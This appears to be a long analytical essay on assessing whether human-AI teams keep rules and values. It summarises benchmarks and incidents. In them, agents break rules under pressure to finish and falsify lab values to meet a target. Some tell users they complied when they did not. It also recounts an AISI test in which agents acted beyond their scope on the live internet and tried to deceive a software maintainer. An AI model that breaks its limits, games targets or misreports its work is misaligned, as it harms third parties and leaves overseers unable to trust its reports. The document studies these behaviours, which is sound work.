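Employees rarely repeat the company's rules when they hand over a task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters, using 97 scenarios and seven fictional organisations with staff directories, internal documents and chat. In each scenario, the agent can fully reach its goal only by breaking a rule. In one version, the rule appears in a document that the task refers to, and in another, the user states the same rule in the instruction.

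They also varied the pressure to finish. In half of these runs, the agent's instructions told it to keep going until the task was done, and an automatic message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives the average violation rates of 12 open models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run:

| Where the rule was | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
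|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The averages do not represent a typical model. Without pressure, six models broke between 50 and 66 per cent of the rules in documents, and the other six broke between 0.5 and 6.2 per cent. The choice of model therefore mattered more than either condition in the table. With pressure, the rate ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b.

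Ignorance of the rules explains almost none of this. In 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In a sample that a language model classified, the agent had written the rule in its own reasoning 89 per cent of the time. So in a scheme like the one Dam and colleagues propose, giving agents the norms is not enough, and the check on plans must be able to stop a plan that the agent prefers.

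In one task, a research grant needed two signatures but had only one. Gemma 4 12B stopped and reported the missing signature, but after the second automatic message it released the payment, using an exception that the rules reserved for a different case. It then reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user had stated the rule, the same model kept refusing to release the payment through all six messages.

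Such reports matter because the report may be all that the employee reads. Lee and colleagues sorted the final reports after 178 violations that had occurred only under pressure:

| Final report | Number |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the agent had complied | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation but justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 |
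| Left the violation out | 2 |

An employee would have learned of a violation from only 67 of the 178 reports, so the assessor needs an independent log. Lee and colleagues used one and counted a violation when the protected payment, file or message had changed.

The study's figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a well-run office. Everyone who could have approved an exception was away, and the agents had no way to send them a request, so the only compliant choice was to stop. The tests also included no proprietary models and used a single program to run the agents.

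### A target on one side and a rule on the other

In Lee and colleagues' test, the pressure came from an instruction to finish, but managers more often apply pressure through targets. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial needs at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory value just above the limit. The model MiniMax-M2.7 treated these values as typing errors without evidence and met the target by replacing them with lower ones.

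A revised version of the paper tests 12 models from 2025 and 2026. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of 25 per cent or more. Opus 4.7's result covers only 40 scenarios, so its true rate in similar scenarios could still be almost 9 per cent. Four language models scored the runs, and no human checked their scores. Some of the tested models already have successors.

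Each scenario has two versions. In the "mandated" version, the user tells the agent that it must reach the target, and in the "incentivised" version the user only mentions what depends on reaching it. Across the 473 pairs in which both runs worked, the agents broke a constraint in 34 per cent of the mandated runs and 29 per cent of the incentivised ones, which suggests that managers would reduce violations only slightly by not explicitly ordering the agent to reach the target.

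The setting can affect compliance much more than the wording does. Two scenarios involve almost the same work, checking whether experimental data pass a statistical threshold and writing a report. Models broke the constraint in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5 per cent when it was for a grant renewal. Li and colleagues suggest that perceived risks and accountability may differ between the two. Each scenario had at most 24 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference this large is a reason not to assume that an agent that passed a check in accounts will also comply in sales.

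A passing result may not hold for the next version of a model either. Li and colleagues ran the same scenarios on the predecessors of nine models. From the older version to the newer one, the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would explain. Both were increases, from 6.3 per cent in GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent in GPT-5.5, and from 40.0 per cent in Grok 4.1 to 62.8 per cent in Grok 4.20.

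The researchers also had each model judge its own runs afterwards. The share of its own violations that a model called unethical ranged from 61 to 96 per cent. Like the agents that wrote the rule down and broke it, these models could often recognise a violation but still committed it during the task.

### What people ask their agents to do

In these benchmarks the researchers wrote the instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the people who give them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to pass the reporting to a program, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

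| How participants reported or gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose examples from which the program would learn | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |
| Wrote instructions in ordinary language (a later experiment) | About 75% |

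The first four rates come from an experiment with 597 people. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results for those who delegated. The last rate comes from participants' own descriptions of their instructions. Outside raters thought only 60 per cent of the instructions were honest.

The 15 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. The dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time. However, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues repeated the analysis with the reported numbers instead of these categories.

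They attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating, which is greater when a person has to spell out the lie ("if the die shows 2, report 6") than when they can turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine. The dial also makes a breach harder to attribute, because an assessor would find no order to lie in the person's instructions and no motive for the false report in the program. The trace should therefore include the setting the person chose and the other settings available. A manager's target of 50 patients a day works much like the dial, since it specifies a result and leaves the method open.

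When people wrote die-roll instructions in ordinary language, they were no more dishonest when instructing machines than when instructing human agents, and in a similar experiment on tax they were only slightly more so. When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of them, although they earned more by complying. Language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Newer models may refuse more often, but an office that replaces a human assistant with an AI agent may still lose someone who would have objected.

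Köbis and colleagues then added warnings. Most of the models still cheated after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that agents follow a rule more often when it is given with the task. A company could have its software attach the relevant rule to every request, since an employee who wants the agent to cheat won't add it. However, somebody would have to write a ban for each kind of task, and Köbis and colleagues doubt this can be done on a large scale.

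### Security tests that went out of scope

Scope matters especially in security testing, because an action that one server's owner has authorised can be a crime on someone else's server. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs (8 per cent).

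| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance was almost all that prevented it.

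Neither the 8 per cent nor the 21 per cent is a good estimate of how often such agents act outside their scope. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, which are present in the public versions. AISI says it can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

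The people who set up the test contributed to the breaches. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the challenge. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary. Its monitoring was not designed to work in real time, so actions that began on 25 July were discovered only on 28 July. The security team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

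OpenAI investigated a similar incident from the same month, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, when agents trained to persist could not solve a task, they rarely gave up and increasingly used forbidden methods. Impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and an agent given such a task can comply only by stopping. In AISI's test, by contrast, a solution within the scope existed, but the faulty prompt led agents to believe there was none.

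The faulty task doesn't explain every case of agents leaving the scope, since AISI reports that this also happened in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. An assessor could estimate the effect of the mistake in the task by comparing the rate of unsanctioned actions in runs with and without it, if the runs were independent. This is the same method as changing the leader's order to the drone and rerunning the check.

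The assessor would also have to say which rule the agents broke. If nobody had written down that the agents could use the internet only to download tools, "out of scope" partly means outside what the testers had in mind, and an agent cannot be held to that as firmly as to a written limit. GitHub's terms of service still applied regardless of any mistake by AISI, and GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the actions violated them.

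AISI is tightening limits on internet access and introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

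## How a team can keep the rules and still act wrongly

A compliance check is designed to detect breaches, so it misses wrongdoing that breaks no rule. Van der Waa and colleagues added their measure of moral values because people can be disrespectful, dishonest or disloyal without breaking the law.

For example, a man writes to the bank's customer desk to close the account of his wife, who died last week. The agent drafts a reply asking for her written consent, and the employee sends it without noticing the request. The reply discloses nothing about the account, so the team has kept the code, but it has treated a grieving man badly.

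The argument works well for the law but less well for other ethical guidelines. Many codes of conduct require honesty and respect, so a legal but misleading reply may still breach the code. But an assessor would probably list a vague clause about respect as unassessed, and the letter to the widower would then not affect the compliance rate.

Disloyalty is the weakest of the three examples, because loyalty can be part of the wrongdoing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software cut emissions only when it detected an official test. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recount that software engineers objected to management but did not tell the authorities. An engineer who disloyally reported the company would have acted better.

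Keeping the rules and acting rightly can come apart in at least six ways.

### No rule covers the case

The drone team's three rules limit low flight over civilians and require quick reports of possible hostiles. None of them forbids hovering at 60 m over a school playground all afternoon to get a good view, even if the drone terrified the children.

Rules written for AI agents may leave out people outside the team. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) studied 40,079 files that developers use to instruct coding agents. In a sample of these files, they found 30 kinds of ethical consideration written as concrete rules. The rules mainly concerned developers, maintainers and others involved in the work, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. An agent could follow every rule in its file and still write an app that tricks people into paying for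 a subscription.

Company codes are also slow to cover new tools. The *2025 Code of Conduct Report* by LRN, which sells ethics and compliance training, found that 15 per cent of codes mentioned AI in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2023. These figures overstate the gap in coverage, since an old confidentiality rule still applies when an agent leaks a file.

A defender of rules can answer that a gap is a fault in one document, which the rule-writer can fix by banning flights over schools. Many rules improve this way, but somebody has to notice the harm first, and Hart's point about unforeseen cases means there will always be another gap. A general duty to avoid needless distress to civilians would have covered the playground from the start, but an expert has to judge what counts as needless.

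### Two rules conflict

Triage rules that favour youth and fitness do not settle the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one, so an expert might accept either. Suppose a hospital team faces this choice 100 times, each time between a man and a woman, and the men are no younger or fitter on average. If the team gives the bed to the man 90 times, its compliance rate is still 100 per cent, even though such a split would almost never happen by chance.

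Van den Bosch and colleagues observe that people have to rely on their own moral values when the guidelines don't cover a situation. In this hospital, those values apparently included a preference for men.

The natural remedy is a rule for breaking ties, such as a lottery, though a lottery would also stop a doctor from acting on a good reason that the guideline omits, such as that a patient has three small children. Discrimination law may already forbid the pattern, in which case the team complied with the triage guideline but broke the law. Both answers are good, but they help only an assessor who looks at the whole series, because none of the 100 decisions looks wrong by itself.

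### A rule permits something wrong

For years, the Dutch tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs, even when the missing amount was small. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority worked partly as a human-agent team, with a risk model selecting applications for officials to check. Some of what it did was illegal, including its use of applicants' nationality, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

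An assessor in 2015 would have passed the decisions as compliant, because they would have had to use the strict reading of the law that the court then endorsed. In 2019 the court changed its mind and decided that the authority did have room to weigh the consequences for a family. This is the best defence of the rules. On that view, the law had never demanded full repayment, and the fault lay with the people who read it too strictly, not with the statute.

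### The letter is met and the purpose defeated

In April 1972, three British rail unions in a pay dispute told their members to follow the rule book strictly and refuse overtime. This severely disrupted train services. The government took the matter to court, where the unions argued that nobody breaks a contract by following the employer's own rules.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*. Lord Denning compared the railwaymen to a driver who deliberately takes a passenger to the station slowly to make him miss his train. The driver does what the contract literally requires, but Denning had no doubt that he breaks it. The other two judges reached the same result through implied terms, one of which was that employees must not follow instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupts the business.

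An agent can produce the same effect unintentionally. If the drone reported every pedestrian within 2 seconds, it would never breach R2, the time limit for reporting possible hostiles, but the leader would soon stop reading the reports.

If the judges were right that working to rule is a breach, an assessor can deal with it by reading each rule in light of its purpose. This would catch the drone's useless reports, provided the assessor tests whether they helped the leader, since a drone has no intention to examine. The approach works less well when people dispute a rule's purpose. A railway worker could reply that safety rules exist for safety, and that the railway needs different rules if its trains run on time only when staff ignore the current ones.

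### The team complies by coincidence

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. He does this because a reputation for cheating would drive customers away. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty, because his prices are honest, but not from duty, because his motive is profit. In Kant's view, only action from duty has moral worth. A customer cannot tell from the prices whether the shopkeeper is acting from duty or for profit.

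An assessor who sees only a team's compliant decisions can't tell whether the human on the team controls them. Control is different from a good motive. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices out of self-interest, still controls his prices. A bank employee who checks every draft because she fears dismissal is also in control, whether or not her motive is good. Her colleague who sends every draft unread lacks that control, yet the assessor could see equally compliant decisions from both.

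Suppose that 1 message in 200 comes from someone who does not hold the account, that the agent always answers such people in full, and that the desk handles 100 messages a month. The colleague gets through a month without a breach whenever no such message arrives:

P(no breach in a month) = 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The careful employee never has a breach. If an assessor initially thinks either employee is equally likely to be at the desk, a month without breaches raises the probability that it is the careful one only from 50 to 62 per cent. This is why Van den Bosch and colleagues call adherence a "weak measure" of normative control, meaning that it correlates with control but does not prove it.

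A perfect year would be much better evidence, because the colleague would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of achieving it. But while a long record makes luck an unlikely explanation, it doesn't show that a human was in control. If the bank replaced the agent with one that never disclosed anything to the wrong person, the colleague could send its drafts unread for years without a breach. To find out whether she was in control, the bank would have to plant a faulty draft and see whether she stopped it.

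The 2021 version of the measure was less strict. Van der Waa and colleagues accepted that people could control a team whose agents did all the work, if the team's behaviour matched both the guidelines and the people's values, and the people experienced control. The unread drafts could meet all three conditions, because the colleague may sincerely feel in charge. The 2025 paper is more precise because it distinguishes experienced control from actual control.

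People can also exercise control before the action. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a crew has already made the moral decision when it launches a guided torpedo. They find it harder to classify a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature. If the only ship to pass is the enemy warship the crew intended to hit, the attack complies, but the same preparations would have killed civilians if a merchant ship with the same engines had passed first.

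The privacy of the bank's customers is equally safe whether the employee was careful or lucky, and the code requires only that she keep it safe. Even Kant accepted, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), that laws can require outward conformity without requiring a good motive. The assessor should therefore score coincidental compliance as compliance, but should not treat the score as proof that somebody was in control or use it to predict compliance in a month with more difficult messages.

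### Breaking a rule serves its purpose better

Sometimes a team acts well by breaking a rule. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. By most accounts, Petrov's instructions required him to report the warning as genuine, so he broke a rule that existed to give the leadership accurate warnings. He later said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log. The participants who relaxed the triage guidelines to save a bed for a sicker patient had a similar justification, though less was at stake.

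The trouble with such stories is selection. Petrov is famous because he was right, whereas the crew of the USS Vincennes trusted their own judgement over a correct identification and killed the passengers of an airliner. A policy of letting people break rules has to be judged on all the occasions when they would do so. Let w be the share of cases in which the rule gives the wrong result, h the share of those cases that the person recognises, and f the share of the other cases in which the person breaks the rule by mistake:

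net gain = w × h − (1 − w) × f

Suppose following a rule is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. A person rightly breaks it in 4 of those cases, but also wrongly breaks it in 10 of the other 95. This leads to 11 bad results, six more than if the person had always obeyed. This comparison counts every error equally, which would be absurd for Petrov, since one of his possible errors could have started a nuclear war.

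Professional codes leave some room for judgement. *Communications of the ACM* describes the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, as a help in deciding, not a rigid set of rules to follow "unthinkingly". How much judgement an AI agent should be allowed is unsettled, and *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a research agenda on ethics in software engineering, includes "When AI should break rules" among its themes. Caution seems sensible, because thousands of copies of an agent may repeat a misjudgement that a person would make in only one case. A person who departs from a rule can at least record the reason at the time, so that whoever issued the rule can judge it.

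### The case for written rules

In each of the six cases, somebody has to know better than the rule. In practice, people who claim to know better often stand to gain from the answer. Köbis and colleagues found far less cheating when participants had to write out what a program should report for each roll of the die than when they could turn a dial towards profit. With a written rule, a team must be similarly precise before it knows which answer will suit it.

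Rules also protect people from the values of whoever is in charge. In the triage paper's example, the single male librarian loses his ward bed when the agent follows a participant who favours women and married people. The participant may be sincere, and a team that acted on these values would score well for complying with them. The guidelines gave no weight to the librarian's gender or marital status, which is better for him and easier to defend to his family.

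People outside the team can argue about a rule before it affects them. When the Dutch authorities prepared a protocol for triage on non-medical grounds, there was a heated public debate about whether it was justified. Nobody could have held that debate about the private judgement of a few hundred doctors. The case of the childcare repayments went less well, but parents and their lawyers could challenge both the rule and a court's interpretation of it, and the court eventually changed its interpretation.

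Finally, an outsider can hold a team to a rule without knowing what its members were thinking. A regulator can compare the reply with the bank's code of conduct, but cannot check an employee's claim that she meant well.

These advantages depend on outsiders being able to read the rules, and often they cannot. According to *Quality matters*, from the Institute of Business Ethics, a 2023 review found public codes at only 54 per cent of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms. Of those 189 codes, 108 met the institute's standard for a good one. Rules of engagement are often secret, so civilians cannot contest them in advance.

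### Whether codes change what people do

A rule can be public, precise and fair and still have no effect. In a 2008 review, Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, found 79 studies of whether companies' codes work:

| Finding | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| The code was effective | 35% |
| Weak positive relationship | 16% |
| No significant relationship | 33% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
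| The code could be counterproductive | One study |

The table shows the number of studies, not the size of effects, so a survey of one firm counts the same as a survey of hundreds. Kaptein and Schwartz attribute much of the disagreement to method. About 61 per cent of the studies asked people for their perceptions, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. In one survey, 91 per cent of managers were satisfied with their company's code, but their satisfaction is weak evidence of how employees behaved.

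Only four studies used more or less objective data. One compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that federal agencies brought against them, and found a slight effect that was not significant. Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because companies in legal trouble have a reason to adopt a code. Following one organisation over time avoids that problem, but without a similar organisation to compare it with, nobody can say how much of a change is due to the code. This applies to Schiphol airport, where damage to company vehicles fell by 25 per cent in the six months after a new code.

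McNamara and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in 2018. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations, such as whether to stay late at work or copy a project's data to a personal drive and continue at home. About half had first seen the ACM code of ethics. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals.

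The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of seeing the code. In a question about collecting users' data, 59 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two options, compared with 46 per cent of those who had not. The groups had only 49 and 56 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points either way. The study also measured only what people said they would do, because the software engineering researchers interviewed in the pilot were reluctant to discuss their own dilemmas.

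More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal behind one of the situations would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but people may remember a story about a company that paid billions better than a list of principles.

Later work suggests that how a company writes and uses a code matters more than whether it has one. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) found that having a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour that people observed at work. The share explained rose to 32 per cent when the analysis also included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether managers embedded it in the organisation. The study also found that codes were counterproductive in some circumstances.

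*The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions* (Koetz and Hudson, 2025) reports an experiment in which 374 people considered a scenario about a manager who receives a gift from a firm that wants a contract. The experiment varied whether the code clearly banned gifts, whether the punishment was severe, and whether colleagues accepted gifts. Colleagues' behaviour had the strongest effect. When colleagues took gifts, a clear code reduced the intention to take one only if severe punishment backed it up, and punishment without a clear rule could make matters worse.

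The best evidence that words can change behaviour comes from honesty oaths, which are shorter than a code. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people play an online game in which they could evade tax for real money. Ten of the 21 oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. An experiment would need more than 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even the largest of these effects, several times as many as McNamara and colleagues had. The experts who chose the oaths also failed to predict which would work best, so an organisation should test its wording before relying on it.

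All these studies concern people working without AI agents. Gao and Banyongrakkul note that nobody has tested whether coding agents follow the ethical instructions in their configuration files, and *(No) Separation of Concerns* proposes to study whether developers notice fewer ethical issues when they work with such agents. Koetz and Hudson's result involved human colleagues, so it leaves open whether agents would have the same effect. An employee who watches an agent release payments every day with only one signature may come to treat the second signature as optional, as she might if a human colleague did it.

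## Measuring ethical conduct beyond the rules

An assessor needs a second measure, values compliance, to catch cases such as the bank's letter to the widower, which broke no rule. Values compliance is the degree to which the team's behaviour matches the moral values of the people concerned, whether or not anyone has written those values down. The assessor can use the same trace for both measures but compares it with a different standard for each. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a person's moral values are not directly accessible, so the assessor has to choose whose values to use and then find out what they are.

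### Whose values to use

Van den Bosch and colleagues measure a team's conduct against its leader's values because they want to know whether the leader controls the team. They define "moral control" as the ability to make the team act in line with one's own moral values. Moral control doesn't require those values to be good. A medic who treats soldiers from her own unit first, and whose agent does the same, has moral control even if patients from other units suffer.

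A profession's values are less personal, but its members don't all share them. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* reports that physicians applied different criteria in triage, and several said parts of the task go beyond official checklists. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) likewise says that experts disagree about triage because there is often no single right answer. An assessor who uses the profession's values should therefore ask several members and report how much they differ.

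The people affected by a team's decisions have the most at stake and are the hardest to ask about its conduct. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a project to build a drone that helps medics with triage on the battlefield. Its researchers consider medics, casualties, commanders and affected civilians from design through to testing, but they can consider civilians without asking them. Casualties may be unable to answer, and each has an interest in being treated first. One solution is to ask former patients or local residents in advance, when they don't know where they would be in the queue.

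A values score can change depending on whose values it uses. The employee who sent the letter to the widower may think it was polite, while her colleagues may find it careless and the widower may find it cruel. Anyone reporting a values score should therefore state whose values it uses, just as they should state which document a compliance score is based on.

### Ways of finding out what people value

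The simplest method is to have people rate statements beforehand, as participants in the pandemic triage experiment did. The answers are easy to turn into numbers but crude. The age question only distinguished people under 60 from people over 60. The family question compared married people who had children at home with people who had none, so it left out single parents. The answers also don't show how much each value matters to a person. Someone who would choose a nurse over an equally ill librarian might not choose a nurse with a cough over a librarian who is dying.

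Choices in dilemmas can reveal how much weight a decision-maker gives to different values. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios in which each answer has a label, such as high or low risk aversion. The scenarios test AI models, but the method comes from moral psychology, and people can answer the same kind of question. A software tool, *ALIGN* (2025), can set a language model to favor a chosen value. When its developers set a model to high "moral desert", it treated a person who had tried to stop a thief before it treated the thief. A weakness of this method is that a choice may not reflect the value in its label. A medic might make the same choice out of fear that the thief is armed.

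Asking team members afterwards whether their team acted ethically covers situations that nobody foresaw, but people have a reason to approve of their own conduct. Van den Bosch and colleagues similarly showed participants four of their patients again and asked how content they were with each decision. The average rating was 3.1, which the researchers interpret as relatively content. If the scale had five points, like the study's other ratings of control, 3.1 is barely above the middle. Contentment also differs from moral approval, since a doctor can be unhappy about a decision she thinks was right. The researchers now suggest reconstructing the situation, having the person decide again, and asking open questions.

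A workshop after an immersive exercise takes the most effort. Van Diggelen and colleagues held one for a project with the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual mission in a fictional country, where an explosion had hit a block of flats. The scenario had two teams, each with three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. One team searched for victims, and the other secretly gathered intelligence to prevent a second attack. A week later the soldiers returned, went through the scenario step by step, and named the values at stake.

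The researchers mapped these values on three levels. The mission level included peace, justice, and the safety and health of citizens and troops. The robot level included accuracy and reliability, and the level for cooperation between people and robots included trust, training and accountability. The soldiers also discussed conflicts between values. One would always put care before speed. Another said that if they had wanted to avoid risks to their own troops, they might as well have stayed at home.

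Before using the map to score a team, an assessor would have to turn "care before speed" into something a trace can show, such as whether the team searched every room before it moved on. The map also contains only the soldiers' view of what citizens value, because only soldiers took part in the workshop. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that such an analysis typically includes ethicists and representatives of civilians.

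### Why the triage study's value scores stayed near zero

Van den Bosch and colleagues scored each triage decision against the values that the participant had stated. If the participant favoured married people, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, the ward scored 0 and home treatment scored −1. They then averaged the 16 decisions in each round:

| Condition | Mean score | Standard deviation |
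|---|---|---|
| Alone | −0.02 | 0.55 |
| Advice | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Divided | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Autonomous | −0.14 | 0.11 |

The overall mean did not differ significantly from zero, and the conditions did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers suggest that participants may have had no moral beliefs about these characteristics, or that the patient cards may have been too abstract to evoke the feelings that moral judgement depends on. They favour a third explanation, that simply asking people about their values did not make them reflect deeply enough.

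The autonomous round suggests that the scoring was also at fault. In that round, the agent acted on the participants' statements and the researchers scored it against those same statements, so it made no difference whether they were sincere or well considered. A sound measure should have given a clearly positive result for participants with stated preferences, but the average was −0.14.

One reason may be that the agent's formula gives severity much more weight than values. Each social characteristic can change a patient's score by at most 0.2, whereas severe symptoms add two points more than mild ones. A mildly ill patient of average fitness scores only 1.8 even if the participant favours that patient on all four characteristics. The ward requires 2, so the patient goes home and the decision scores −1. The bed shortage has a similar effect. With three intensive-care beds and six ward beds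 for 16 patients, at least seven must go home unless a bed becomes free, even if the participant favours them.

Another explanation is that the instructions let participants apply personal values only where the guidelines gave no clear answer. A participant who followed the instructions exactly would have had few opportunities to apply their own values, so a score near zero could be a sign of obedience.

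The standard deviation of 0.98 in the advice round is also puzzling. It is almost the largest possible for averages between −1 and +1, so nearly every participant would need an average close to −1 or +1. That is hard to reconcile with six ward beds, since placing a favoured patient in a ward scores 0. The figure may be a misprint, or the researchers may have added up several characteristics for each patient. They don't explain how to score a married man when the participant favours both married people and women.

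A better score would use only pairs of equally ill patients who compete for the same bed. If values play no part, the favoured patient should get the bed about half the time. Chance alone would give the favoured patient the bed in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2 per cent of the time.

### Cadets whose answers changed with the advice

Even a good method can produce different answers at different times. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a person for 21 of them and a humanoid robot for the other 41. Both gave the same support, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

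The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between soldiers' and civilians' lives. The five options ran from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with about 4 million. At first, 61 per cent chose one of the three compromises in between. The cadets then received written advice from their adviser to minimise total deaths and answered again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they answered a third time.

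| | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 10 of 21 (48%) | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| Changed it again after the opposite advice | 10 of those 10 | 18 of those 20 |

Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first advice, 16 returned to their original answer in the end. Across the whole group, 19 cadets gave a final answer that protected civilians more than their original one, and only one gave a final answer that protected them less.

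The two kinds of adviser had almost the same effect, but the groups were small. The margin of error on the difference between 48 and 49 per cent is about 26 percentage points either way, so one kind could be considerably more persuasive. Every cadet received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answer simply because someone asked again. They also all received the two recommendations in the same order, so the return towards protecting civilians may reflect the second recommendation, the cadets' original views, or both. Tossell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the cadets' values changed or only their choices.

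When measuring values compliance, it is hard to decide which answer to use as the standard. The cadets' median answer was the second option before the two recommendations, the third between them, and the second again after both. A team that carried out the third option would therefore match the median cadet only if the assessor asked between the recommendations. An agent could raise its team's values score by persuading the leader, without changing what the team does.

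To prevent this, the assessor should record people's values before the agent gives any advice. But people who have never done the task may not know what they think about it. The triage researchers recorded values at a good moment, after participants had done a round alone and before their first round with an agent.

Asking the cadets whether they trusted the adviser would not have solved the problem. One cadet who worked with the robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", yet nearly half of the cadets in the robot group changed their answers. Very few cadets in either group said they were just following the adviser.

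### Medics and an AI that shares their preferences

If people's values can be measured, developers can also build them into an agent. In the Moment, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), is based on this idea. It investigates whether people are more willing to hand over decisions to an AI system that shares their priorities.

In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials with military medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), the medics first worked through triage scenarios on a computer and in virtual reality. The scenarios measured, for example, whether participants would treat an injured attacker or the victim first, and whether they would favour someone from a similar military background when the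 injuries were comparable. An AI system then played a lead medic whose preferences either matched or clashed with the participant's. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI system, so their opinion of AI could not affect their answers. Dstl's account does not include results.

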